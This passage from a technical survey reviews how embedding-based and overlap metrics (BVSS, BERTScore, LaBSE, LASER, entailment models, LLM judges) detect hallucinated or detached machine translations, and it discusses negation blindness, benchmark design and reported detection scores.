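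Better embeddings would not fully solve this. Suppose "opened" had its own cluster while "closed" and "shut" stayed together. C's BVSS would fall to 7/9, or 0.78, which is still above A's 0.75, because A leaves out "was" and "after" and the symmetric formula penalizes omissions. BVSS-system ignores omissions, so it would rank the two correctly, with 1 for A and 7/8 for C. This directed form is the better choice for detecting hallucinations in this case, but only if the embeddings separate the opposites.

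Clustering can join words in chains, because a merge needs just one close pair. For example, "shut" may end up in the same cluster as "opened" because both are near "closed". If a reference word links two output clusters that were separate before, the pooled count can fall below I(S), and with a fixed cut-off the score can exceed 1. Word order still doesn't affect the score, so the two sentences about the police and the gunman get a perfect score against each other. Repetition doesn't affect it either, because a repeated word adds no cluster, so an oscillatory output that repeats the correct content ten times scores the same as one that includes it once.

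### BERTScore

BVSS gives a word the same embedding in every sentence and treats any two words as either alike or different. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) drops both simplifications. It uses embeddings from BERT and related language models, which were trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gets an embedding that depends on its whole sentence.

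BERTScore computes the cosine similarity between every token of the output and every token of the reference, then pairs each token with its closest counterpart. With r₁ … rₘ for the embeddings of the reference's tokens and s₁ … sₙ for those of the output's,

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, sⱼ)

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, sⱼ)

and F1 is again 2PR/(P + R). Recall asks how well the output covers the reference. Precision asks whether each output token has a counterpart in the reference, so it is the half that should react to invented content.

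A single false word barely changes the average. If the eight unchanged words in output C match perfectly and "closed" and "opened" have a similarity of 0.8, recall is 8.8/9, or 0.98. In a 100-word text with one such word, it would be 0.998.

An optional weighting helps a little. It multiplies each token's similarity by its inverse document frequency,

idf(w) = −log(share of reference sentences that contain w)

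and divides by the sum of the weights. A word like "the", which occurs in most sentences, then counts for almost nothing. If only "bridge", "closed", "monday" and "flood" had any weight, and equal weight at that, C's recall would fall to 3.8/4, or 0.95.

BERTScore matches even an invented word to its closest counterpart, so raw scores bunch near the top of the scale. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues scored a million random pairs of sentences, took the average b, and rescaled each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.80, C's 0.98 would become 0.90. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it can't make the metric better at detecting unfaithful text.

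BERTScore measured ordinary translation quality clearly better than BLEU. For single German sentences translated into English, its F1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. (Kendall's coefficient is based on how many pairs of outputs the metric and the judges put in the same order.) On image captions from twelve systems, BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89 with one human measure of quality, while its precision had a correlation of −0.11. Because the two can differ this much, a paper should report which one it used. The judges rated the captions' overall quality, not whether details were invented, so these results do not show that precision is useless for detecting additions.

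Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to measuring faithfulness, using pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words. Some pairs differ in meaning because words have been swapped, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore distinguished true paraphrases from false ones with an AUROC of 0.69, while BLEU was near chance at 0.53. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore reached 0.76 and BLEU 0.71. Context therefore lets BERTScore detect some reversals that a bag of words cannot, but an AUROC of 0.69 means it still scores a false paraphrase above a true one about three times in ten.

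The same calculation works without a reference. Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020), in *FFCI*, estimated faithfulness by comparing a summary with its source article, and used a reference to measure two other qualities. Precision against the reference measures focus, their term for the share of the summary that is important, and recall against the reference measures coverage. Low recall against a long article would not be a fault, because a summary is supposed to leave most of the article out.

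### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder is a neural network that produces one embedding for a whole sentence. Some encoders accept many languages and place a sentence and its translation close together, so a metric can compare a German source with its English output without a reference. Which sentences an encoder places close together depends on the task it was trained on.

*Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) describes LASER, a sentence encoder trained through translation. A single encoder handles 93 languages, using a shared vocabulary of word pieces and no label for the input language. It is a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions and produces 1,024 numbers for each word piece. The sentence's vector keeps the largest value at each of the 1,024 positions. During training, a second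 network, the decoder, translates the sentence into English or Spanish with no information about the original except this vector. After training on 223 million sentence pairs, Artetxe and Schwenk discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

For this task, the embedding must hold whatever information the decoder needs, including whether the bridge closed or opened. But the task doesn't directly constrain cosine similarity, so the vectors for the two sentences about the bridge can be close together as long as the decoder can distinguish them.

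LaBSE, from Google, learned by choosing translations. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, started from a BERT-like model that had already learned to fill in hidden words in 17 billion sentences and in pairs of translations. They then trained it on batches of N sentence pairs to pick out the translation yᵢ of each sentence xᵢ from all the translations in the batch. The quantity to minimise, in one direction, is

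L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m) / (exp(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m) + Σₙ≠ᵢ exp(φ(xᵢ, yₙ))) ]

Here φ is the similarity of two embeddings. The margin m, set at 0.3, is subtracted from the correct translation's similarity, so that translation has to score clearly higher than the others. The margin improved accuracy a great deal. Without one, the models found the right translation of a United Nations sentence only about 60% of the time, while the final LaBSE averaged 89.5%.

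LaBSE's training does optimize similarity, but the wrong answers are the translations of other sentences in the batch. In a batch of 4,096 pairs, each sentence has 4,095 wrong translations, nearly all of them about something else. A sentence about a bridge being opened will hardly ever be a wrong answer for one about the same bridge being closed. The encoder can therefore do very well by getting the topic and main content right. Feng and colleagues also tried choosing wrong answers that were similar to the right one, but found no further gain in retrieval.

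When they later used LaBSE to collect translations from the web, they kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6, because a manual check suggested that such pairs were likely to be full or partial translations. A partial translation is good enough for training data, but in a faithfulness check the unmatched part may be the hallucination.

Sentence-BERT, a third encoder, was trained on entailment data, according to *Are the Best Multilingual Document Embeddings simply Based on Sentence Embeddings?* (2023). This data consists of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so the training included contradictions.

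| Encoder | Training task | What tends to make two sentences close |
|---|---|---|
| LASER | write the translation from the embedding alone | they call for similar translations |
| LaBSE | pick the translation from a batch | they could be translations of each other, compared with random alternatives |
| Sentence-BERT | sort pairs into entailment, contradiction and neither | one follows from the other |

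The training task affects how closely an encoder's scores match human ratings. On a standard set of English sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), LaBSE's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, and Sentence-BERT's had a correlation of 0.79. Feng and colleagues suspect that training on translation pairs taught LaBSE to recognise equivalence but not to grade degrees of overlap in meaning. This hardly limits LaBSE's ability to find detached output, but it may seriously limit its ability to judge output that is nearly right.

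### Why opposites lie close together

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Opposites are the standard exception, because people write "hot" and "cold" about the same soup and "closed" and "opened" about the same bridge. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, reviews two decades of evidence that antonyms, and words for things of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog", can look as similar as true synonyms. Different numbers and names also share contexts. "2%" and "20%" both follow "grew by", and the names of two London politicians occur in much the same sentences.

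Negation also poses a problem because "not" is only one short word in an otherwise unchanged sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. Two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars, identical except that one has "may" and the other "may very well", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

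An embedding model can score well on MTEB, the most common benchmark for embeddings, without distinguishing a statement from its denial. Seven of MTEB's eight task types rely on similarity between embeddings, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), which proposes an add-on to reduce this blindness to negation, argues that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic.

The vectors can still contain this information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text half of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The shifts for different concepts had fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. For two vectors of length 1 a distance d apart, the cosine is 1 − d²/2, so a shift of 0.31 leaves a cosine of 0.95. A program that looks for this change can find it, but it affects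 a similarity score about as little as a slight rewording would.

Artetxe and Schwenk's results for LASER fit this explanation. They trained a small classifier on pairs of fixed LASER embeddings to predict whether one English sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. It was right 73.9% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The classifier received all the numbers in both vectors, whereas cosine similarity reduces them to a single number.

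### Tests that change one thing at a time

Single examples such as the Fulbright sentences cannot show how often similarity fails. A fair test is hard to design because people reverse a statement by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of them. In the pairs Frias (2026) collected for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, the share of distinct words in either text that appeared in both was about 72% for a natural reversal and its original, and about 6% for a full restatement and its original. The bridge example has the same bias, with 78% overlap for C and 40% for A.

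Frias used nine set-ups of seven English and multilingual encoders to compare such reversals and restatements on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, AUROC was exactly 0, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every restatement. In the other five, it was at most 0.04. Taken alone, these results would suggest that embeddings get negation backwards.

To separate wording from meaning, Frias then wrote four versions of each of 20 sentences. Two kept the meaning and two reversed it, with one of each close to the original wording and one far from it. A matched pair for the bridge example would be "the bridge was shut on monday after the flood" and "the bridge was opened on monday after the flood", which share the same number of words with the reference. When Frias compared only versions with similar overlap, AUROC for telling the same meaning from the opposite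 one ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. With close wording, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 across the tasks.

Encoders therefore differ widely, and good ones do detect a reversal. But all nine set-ups responded far more reliably to wording, separating close from distant wording with an AUROC of at least 0.975. The best thresholds for closely and distantly worded pairs also differed, by a median of 0.26. A single threshold therefore can't suit both groups, and nobody knows in advance how freely a system will paraphrase. The experiment is small, with 80 pairs by one author, and the 95% interval around its top score of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1. Even so, the contrast between the lopsided test and the balanced one is too large for sample size alone to explain.

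Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, ran a much larger test across languages. They turned each English sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, made one change to the graph, and generated a new English sentence from it. They used an entailment model to filter out changes that kept the meaning. An encoder passes an item if its embedding of a translation of the original sentence, say into Finnish, is closer to that of the original than to that of the altered sentence. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows accuracy on one of their three datasets, averaged over about 200 languages, for LaBSE and for the best and weakest models.

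| Change to the English sentence | Multilingual E5-instruct | LaBSE | Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation added | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| roles swapped (who did it to whom) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| word replaced by its antonym | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| word replaced by a broader one (penguin → bird) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Negation was the easiest change to catch on average across models, despite its reputation for being hard, although LaBSE handled it no better than the others. LaBSE came second overall, ahead of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

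These accuracies look better than Frias's, but there are two reasons not to treat them as detection rates. First, the encoder is given both the correct sentence and the false one and only has to score the correct one higher, whereas a detector in use has a single output and must decide whether a similarity of, say, 0.93 is too low. Second, the altered sentences differ from the originals in more than the intended change. In the dataset above, their median length is 20 tokens, compared with 24 for the originals, so regenerating them from a graph evidently lost or compressed some wording, which may have made them easier to reject.

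Two of the findings are discouraging for detecting hallucinations. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though each paragraph contained only one altered sentence. Accuracy was also higher for languages with more web text, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77. These encoders are weakest in languages with little training text, where detached translations are most common.

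Encoders do worse on numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, if the question is who owns over 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. An encoder passes if it places the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Average accuracy across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and older designs 51%. The best single result was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was at chance.

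This task is harder than checking a number against a reference. It requires an encoder to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a faithfulness check only needs "5%" to lie noticeably further from "20%" than another "20%" does. The result shows that similarity doesn't indicate whether a figure satisfies a condition, but changing a figure could still lower the similarity score.

*What is in a name?* (2025), however, found that changing only the character's name in a short story could shift the story's embedding significantly. The paper treats this as a bias, because a story's theme does not depend on its character's name. The same sensitivity could be useful for measuring faithfulness, since replacing "Zac Goldsmith" with "Zac Goldwin" is an error. But the shift probably depends on how unusual the name is, not on whether it is wrong, and a correct name spelled differently might also shift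 the embedding.

### Training that separates opposites

If an encoder places opposites close together because nothing in its training pushed them apart, the obvious remedy is to add training examples that separate them. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 50,000 sentences, giving each up to four negated versions (with "not", with "no" or "never", with a prefix such as "un-", and with an opposite verb) and two hedged ones, with words such as "probably". They discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original, which left about 31,000 sentences with their variants. They then trained MPNet, a strong English encoder, to place each original near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones.

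The table gives cosine similarities with "Global warming is real" before and after this training.

| Content of the compared sentence | MPNet | After training |
|---|---|---|
| flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| doubt, because the evidence is too thin | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| emphatic agreement, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

After training, the emphatic agreement was closer to the statement than the flat denial was, reversing the original order. On NevIR, a test where two documents differ in a negation and the encoder must match each to its own query, the share of pairs with both matches correct rose from 8% to 41%. Random guessing gives 25%. The original encoder could fall below that because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it always gets one wrong. On Cannot, a collection of sentence pairs for testing translation metrics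 on negation, the Spearman correlation with the correct scores rose from 0.35 to 0.56.

However, the training lowered the encoder's average score for finding relevant documents from 43.1 to 35.8, and its agreement with human ratings of similarity from 80.3 to 77.5. More training examples brought larger gains on negation and larger losses elsewhere. The gains are also limited to what the examples contain, and nothing in them teaches an encoder to distinguish 2% from 20%, or one mayor from another.

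The training is also designed to teach the encoder to give "I will go to school" and "I will probably go to school" similar vectors, even though dropping "probably" is a common way for a summary to overstate its source.

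## Detecting fluent translations that have lost the meaning

Translations detached from the source should be easier to detect with embedding scores than reversed or overstated sentences, since almost nothing in them resembles the source or the reference. However, a good free translation can also look unlike the reference.

### Two scores and two thresholds

Martindale and colleagues measured fluency and adequacy separately. They flag an output h with reference r if

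fluency(h) > τ_f and adequacy(h, r) < τ_a

where τ_f and τ_a are thresholds. Outputs below the fluency threshold don't count because their broken language already warns the reader.

The fluency score comes from work on judging grammaticality. A 5-gram language model estimates p₅, the probability of each word given the four words before it. Rare words have low probabilities even in perfect sentences, so the score compares p₅ with p₁, the word's probability regardless of context:

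s(w) = −log p₅(w) / log p₁(w)

Suppose a word accounts for one in 10,000 words of English text but follows a particular four-word sequence one time in ten. Its score is −(log 0.1 / log 0.0001), or −0.25. If it follows that sequence only one time in a million, its score is −1.5. A score closer to zero means the word fits its context better.

The sentence's score is the average of its word scores after the best and worst quarters are dropped, so one unusual name can't distort it. This trimmed average had a correlation of 0.36 with human fluency ratings, the highest of eight variants. A variant based on the single worst word had a correlation of 0.04. Martindale and colleagues trained the language model on the English side of the translation system's training data because they expected fluent errors to resemble that data more than the input.

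The fluency threshold was set so that 90% of human-written reference sentences would pass. Of the real system outputs that people considered fluent, 89% passed, and 61% of the outputs that passed were fluent, which gives an F1 of 0.73. But 57% of all the outputs were fluent, so passing everything would give the same F1. The fluency test therefore filters out very little, and the result depends mainly on the adequacy score.

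To measure adequacy, they compared BLEU, averaged embeddings and BVSS, their score based on clusters of similar words. The table shows each score's correlation with human adequacy ratings and its F1 in a second test on artificial mismatches.

| Adequacy score | Correlation with human ratings | F1 on artificial mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 0.30 | 91.3% |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 96.7% |
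| BVSS-system | 0.47 | 99.1% |
| BVSS-reference | 0.54 | 99.0% |
| BVSS | 0.54 | 99.2% |
| BLEU and BVSS together | not reported | 99.7% |

BVSS beat BLEU on all six language pairs in the correlation test. BVSS-system, the form that reacts to added content, was barely ahead of BLEU. That small lead is only weak evidence against using BVSS-system to detect hallucinations, because an adequate output can still add something false.

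The final method classifies an output as inadequate only if both its BLEU and BVSS scores are low. In the bridge example, the faithful paraphrase (A) passes despite a BLEU of 0, because its BVSS is 0.75 under the word clusters assumed earlier. The detached sentence about friendly staff (B) scores low on both and is flagged. The sentence saying that the bridge was opened (C) scores high on both and passes.

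### What the random mismatches test

Martindale and colleagues set the adequacy thresholds by pairing human reference translations at random and treating one sentence in each pair as system output. They chose each threshold so that 99% of these pairs counted as inadequate. The F1 figures come from a new set of random pairs, mixed with real translations as the good examples.

This test is much easier than the real task. Two random news sentences usually share little beyond common words, whereas the strongly detached translation about a Stockholm hotel still shares the city with its source. The good examples were also easy because they excluded the tenth of real translations that people had rated lowest. An F1 of 99.7% shows that the method can tell an unrelated sentence from a decent translation, which is a necessary first step, but not how it handles partly detached translations or poor ones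 that still follow the source.

Recall on the mismatches was 99.1% for BLEU alone, 99.0% for BVSS alone, and 99.8% for the two together. A rule that requires both scores to be low can't detect more mismatches than either score alone at the same thresholds, so the combined rule presumably used looser thresholds.

Martindale and colleagues could not measure the method's precision or recall in detecting fluent but inadequate translations, because no dataset with human labels for such translations existed at the time.

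### How often translation systems made the error

They then ran the detector on 36 systems that translated TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language, they built three neural systems and three statistical ones, an older kind that assembles translations from stored phrases. They trained one of each kind on general text, one on TED talks only, and one on both.

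The detector flagged less than 2% of the 1,982 test segments for every system. The general Chinese system that produced the sentence about going to bed had the highest rate. Neural systems had higher rates than statistical ones, and the gap was widest among systems with low BLEU. Further training on TED talks reduced the errors, but training on TED talks alone did not always prevent them. One neural system trained only on TED talks translated a Farsi sentence as "there 's a lot of gamers" when the reference was "get smarter incentives".

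Martindale and colleagues thought the true rates were probably lower, since the fluency test passes too many translations as fluent. That holds only if the detector misses few real errors, which they couldn't check. The comparison between neural and statistical systems is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same detector judged both. The fluency score might have favoured statistical systems, which use similar language models to choose their words. If so, their bad translations would have been more likely to be flagged, yet the detector still flagged more from the neural systems.

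The finding that better systems make fewer of these errors calls for more caution. The method can't flag a segment with a high BLEU score, so some negative relation between a system's BLEU score and its number of flagged segments is built in.

### A German-English dataset with human labels

Guerreiro and colleagues supplied the missing labels three years later. They trained a neural system on two-thirds of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. For each of ten detectors, they took the 250 translations it ranked worst and another 250 from its worst 0.4%. Removing overlaps left 3,415 translations for professional translators to label.

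One count of the translations has 294 hallucinations, of which 118 are fully detached, 90 are strongly detached and 86 are oscillatory, meaning that the output repeats itself. Another 1,073 translations had lesser errors and 2,048 were correct. A later count of the same data has 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors, so the two counts classify 29 translations differently.

The labels were unkind to several older detectors:

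- Calling any output with a chrF below 1% a hallucination, as earlier researchers had done, flagged two translations out of about 1.3 million.
- Looking for identical outputs from different sources flagged 47 of the labelled translations, but only ten were hallucinations and 18 were correct.
- Looking for repeated 4-grams flagged 32, all of them oscillatory hallucinations, but missed the other 54.

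The best detector that needed no reference was the translation system's own confidence, the average log-probability of the L tokens in its output:

confidence = (1/L) Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source and yₖ is the k-th token of the output. This resembles the fluency score of Martindale and colleagues, but the probability also depends on the source. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is a likely English sentence but an unlikely translation of a German sentence about opening windows. A system can still produce such a sentence if it assigns low probability to every other translation too.

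### Comparing the output with its source

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) used these labels to test detectors based on sentence encoders. They used LASER and LaBSE to measure the cosine similarity between the German source and the English output. They also used a multilingual entailment model, multiplying the probability that the output follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the output. An invented detail lowers the first probability, and an omission lowers the second.

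The comparison also included two scores that need a reference translation, chrF and COMET. COMET is a neural network that predicts translation quality, and COMET-QE is a version of it that works without a reference. ALTI uses the translation system's internals to estimate how much the source tokens contributed to each output token.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, and its precision when the threshold is loose enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

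| Detector | Needs a reference | AUROC, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 0.754 | 0.896 | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| COMET | yes | 0.834 | 0.877 | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| COMET-QE | no | 0.702 | 0.661 | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LASER | no | 0.794 | 0.912 | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | no | 0.917 | 0.985 | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Entailment model | no | 0.909 | 0.987 | 24.1% | 60.4% |
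| System's confidence | no | 0.830 | 0.935 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI | no | 0.849 | 0.987 | 12.5% | 67.4% |

LaBSE and the entailment model did best overall, even though chrF and COMET had a human translation to compare with. It is less clear whether embeddings beat word overlap, because LaBSE and chrF differ both in method and in the text they compare the output with. chrF can't compare the output with the German source, as LaBSE does, because a German sentence and its English translation share few runs of letters.

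chrF and COMET make a closer pair, as both use references. COMET was clearly better on all hallucinations together, but chrF was slightly better on fully detached ones. Counting shared letters therefore works fairly well when an output has nothing to do with its reference. It does worse on the other types, where part of the content may survive.

Dale and colleagues attribute LaBSE's lead over LASER to its training on ranking translations. In that training, it learned to reject unrelated sentences, which look much like fully detached outputs. LaBSE was also the only detector that clearly scored fully detached outputs below partially detached ones, and both below all other outputs. However, it scored translations with lesser errors much like correct ones. No detector separated strongly detached outputs well from correct translations.

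Even with an AUROC of 0.917, a person using LaBSE would have to check about 1,120 of the 3,415 translations to find 291 of the 323 hallucinations. Using chrF would mean checking about 2,020, and its precision of 14.4% is a small gain over the 9.5% expected from picking translations at random. For fully detached outputs, however, most of LaBSE's flags were correct.

These precisions don't carry over to ordinary use. The dataset was sampled from a larger pool of translations, which Dale and colleagues put at 1.8 million and Guerreiro and colleagues at 1.3 million after removing badly matched pairs. Hallucinations are far rarer in either pool than in the sample, which would lower precision. But most of the good translations in the pool are easier to recognise than those in the sample, which would raise it. The data don't show which effect is larger.

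The sampling may also favour LaBSE. The sample deliberately includes good translations that chrF, COMET-QE and the system's confidence had ranked among the worst. LaBSE, LASER and the entailment model were not used to select translations, so their worst false alarms may never have been labelled. A fairer comparison would use all the detectors to select translations.

Dale and colleagues also used LaBSE to repair translations. For each of 200 difficult sentences, the system produced ten alternatives, and they kept the one that LaBSE placed closest to the source. Three people judged the results. Choosing by LaBSE, COMET-QE or ALTI cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, with LaBSE slightly ahead. COMET-QE detected hallucinations poorly but worked well here, probably because it was trained on ratings of mostly decent translations and so can pick out the best of several candidates.

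### Eighteen translation directions

All of these results come from one system translating German into English. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 18 translation directions. It paired English with five languages that have plenty of training text (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), as well as Spanish with Yoruba. The system was a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. *OTTAWA* (2024), which tests a word-alignment detector, reports that the *HalOmi* dataset contains 2,865 translations.

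Professional translators marked each word that had no counterpart in the source. They did not mark a wrong word if they could think of a reasonable link to a source word. A translation with one or two marked words counted as a small hallucination, one with three or more as a partial hallucination, and one with nearly all its words marked as a full hallucination. A detector's score is the share of pairs of translations with different labels that it ranks in the right order, which equals AUROC when there are only two labels.

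This time LaBSE, the entailment model and the other main detectors all helped select the translations, and LaBSE's lead disappeared. Averaged over all directions, the system's confidence scored 0.79 on hallucinations, LaBSE 0.78, LASER 0.75 and the entailment model 0.67. Dale and colleagues attribute the change to the wider range of languages, though the fairer selection may also have contributed.

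The results depend on the languages. The next table gives average scores for detecting hallucinations and omissions together. BLASER-QE is a model that uses the SONAR embeddings of two texts to predict how similar the texts are in meaning.

| Detector | Languages with much training text | Languages with little |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Entailment model | 0.79 | 0.52 |
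| LASER | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| System's confidence | 0.69 | 0.67 |

In the languages with little text, the entailment model's performance fell almost to chance, and LaBSE lost most of its advantage over the translation system's confidence. Even among these languages, LaBSE's scores ranged from 0.82 for English into Yoruba to 0.57 for Kashmiri into English. BLASER-QE held up best, which suggests that an embedding method can work in such languages if its encoder covers them well and it is trained further to judge similarity.

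Some English-to-Spanish examples show why a single threshold fails even in an easy pair of languages.

| Source | Output | Human label | LaBSE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bare time stamp | a sentence about a social security bill | full hallucination | 0.09 |
| "Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" (why don't you do it?) | full hallucination | 0.29 |
| "Jeez." | "Dios mío." (my God) | correct | 0.48 |
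| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." (see you later, friend) | hallucinated word | 0.63 |
| a sentence about Newt Gingrich, former Speaker of the House | the same, with "House" expanded to "House of Representatives" | hallucinated words | 0.96 |

A threshold between 0.29 and 0.48 would flag the two detached outputs but not the correct one. Any threshold that flags the added "amigo" also flags "Dios mío", a good translation of slang. The last row shows a problem with the labels more than with LaBSE. The added words are true and any reader would infer them, but the rule counts them whether or not they mislead.

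Dale and colleagues also tested whether artificial hallucinations can stand in for natural ones. They weakened the part of the system that passes information from the source to the output, which made it hallucinate more, and had people label the results. The system's confidence scored higher than ALTI on natural hallucinations (0.79 versus 0.74) but lower on artificial ones (0.72 versus 0.83). Since artificial errors from the same system can reverse a ranking, randomly paired sentences are an even weaker basis for choosing between detectors.

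### Language models against embeddings

In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) used the HalOmi data to compare eight large language models with four kinds of embeddings. They showed each language model the source and the output and asked whether the output was a hallucination. For the embeddings, they set a threshold on cosine similarity. They chose the prompts and thresholds on 301 translations between German and English, of which only 29 were hallucinations, and tested on the other 16 translation directions.

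They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false flags, and TN and FN the numbers of outputs rightly and wrongly left unflagged, then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Unlike AUROC, MCC depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.85 if half the outputs are hallucinated, but 0.36 if 1% are.

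Meta's Llama3-70B had an average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.63 in languages with a lot of training text, compared with 0.46 for BLASER-QE. Ten of the 12 new detectors, including some form of plain embedding similarity, beat BLASER-QE in these languages. Embeddings did best of all on translations from Arabic, Russian or Chinese into English.

The ranking of the methods changed for languages with little text. Claude Sonnet had the highest average score, but was about level with BLASER-QE, which missed more hallucinations. Scores were lower overall, but not because hallucinations were rarer, since they made up 15% to 72% of these outputs and only 3% to 21% of the others. For embeddings, the thresholds may explain part of the drop, because a cut-off that suits German may not suit Yoruba. Between Spanish and Yoruba, the best embedding scored 0.12 and Claude Opus scored 0.28, which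 are both poor results.

Some of these averages are based on very few errors. The English-to-Russian set contains five hallucinations in 146 translations, so detecting one more or one fewer can change its MCC considerably.

In an additional test, Benkirane and colleagues measured how well each method rated the severity of hallucinations, and embeddings scored higher than language models. SONAR similarity scored 0.86 in languages with a lot of text and 0.73 in the others, while GPT-4o scored 0.77 and 0.48. The format probably lowered the language models' scores, because they could give only four answers, which produced many ties, whereas cosine similarities almost never tie. One language model scored 0.04 in one translation direction, far below chance, which suggests that the measure counted ties as mistakes. The test therefore doesn't establish that embeddings measure severity better.

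The language models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far more capable but still have difficulty with rarer languages. GPT-5.4, for example, produces translations from Kanuri that are detached from the source text.

### Fluent outputs in three tasks

SHROOM, a 2024 competition, tested detectors on text chosen for its fluency. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe its 4,000 model outputs: 1,500 translations, 1,500 dictionary definitions of words in context, and 1,000 paraphrases. In one of their examples, a system paraphrased "I am not sure where my phone is" as a question about locating any Android mobile. Five people judged whether each output contained only information that the reference supported, and the majority decided the label.

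In one of the competition's two tracks, teams knew which model had written each output and could examine the model, while in the other they had only the texts. *TU Wien at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Arzt, Azarbeik and colleagues, 2024) describes several detectors, two of which allow an unusually direct comparison of spelling with embeddings. Both match every word of one sentence to the most similar word of the other and average the similarities. The first measures similarity by spelling, as 1/(1 + L), where L is the fewest letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other. For example, "flood" and "flooding" differ by three letters, so their similarity is 0.25. The second uses the cosine similarity of word embeddings.

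| Detector | Accuracy, texts only | Accuracy, model known |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not a hallucination" | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Word matching by embeddings | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| Word matching by spelling | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Organisers' baseline, a prompted 7-billion-parameter language model | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Entailment-based model, tuned on SHROOM data | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| Best team | 84.7% | 81.3% |

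The detector that compared spelling beat the one that compared word embeddings by two to three points in both SHROOM tracks, so comparing meanings gave no advantage here. The gap is small, though, and based on one set of embeddings. Both detectors were only modestly better than giving the same answer every time. A model trained on entailment data, summaries and then SHROOM's own labels did much better.

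Arzt and colleagues also tried BERTScore on the practice data and got an accuracy of 67%. They treated scores below 0.5 as hallucinations, but few raw BERTScores are likely to be that low, so a better threshold might have given a different result.

Part of the remaining error comes from the labels. The five annotators split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. Mickus and colleagues note that a detector that guessed on these and was right on all the rest would get about 85%, roughly what the best team achieved. The best system from Arzt and colleagues was right on 81% of all outputs and on 89% of those where at most one annotator disagreed. This implies about 61% on the three-to-two splits, slightly better than guessing.

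Some labels decided by a clear majority also look wrong. One Russian source sentence can mean either "her feet ached" or "her legs hurt", because Russian uses one word for feet and legs. The reference has "feet" and the output has "legs", but four of the five annotators called the output a hallucination. Arzt and colleagues, two of whom are native Russian speakers, suspect that annotators mostly compared outputs with the reference and ignored the source. In another item, the reference has "I stand corrected" and the output contains "The Beer of His Words Back", but four of the five annotators accepted the output as supported.

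## Agreement with human judgements in summarisation and dialogue

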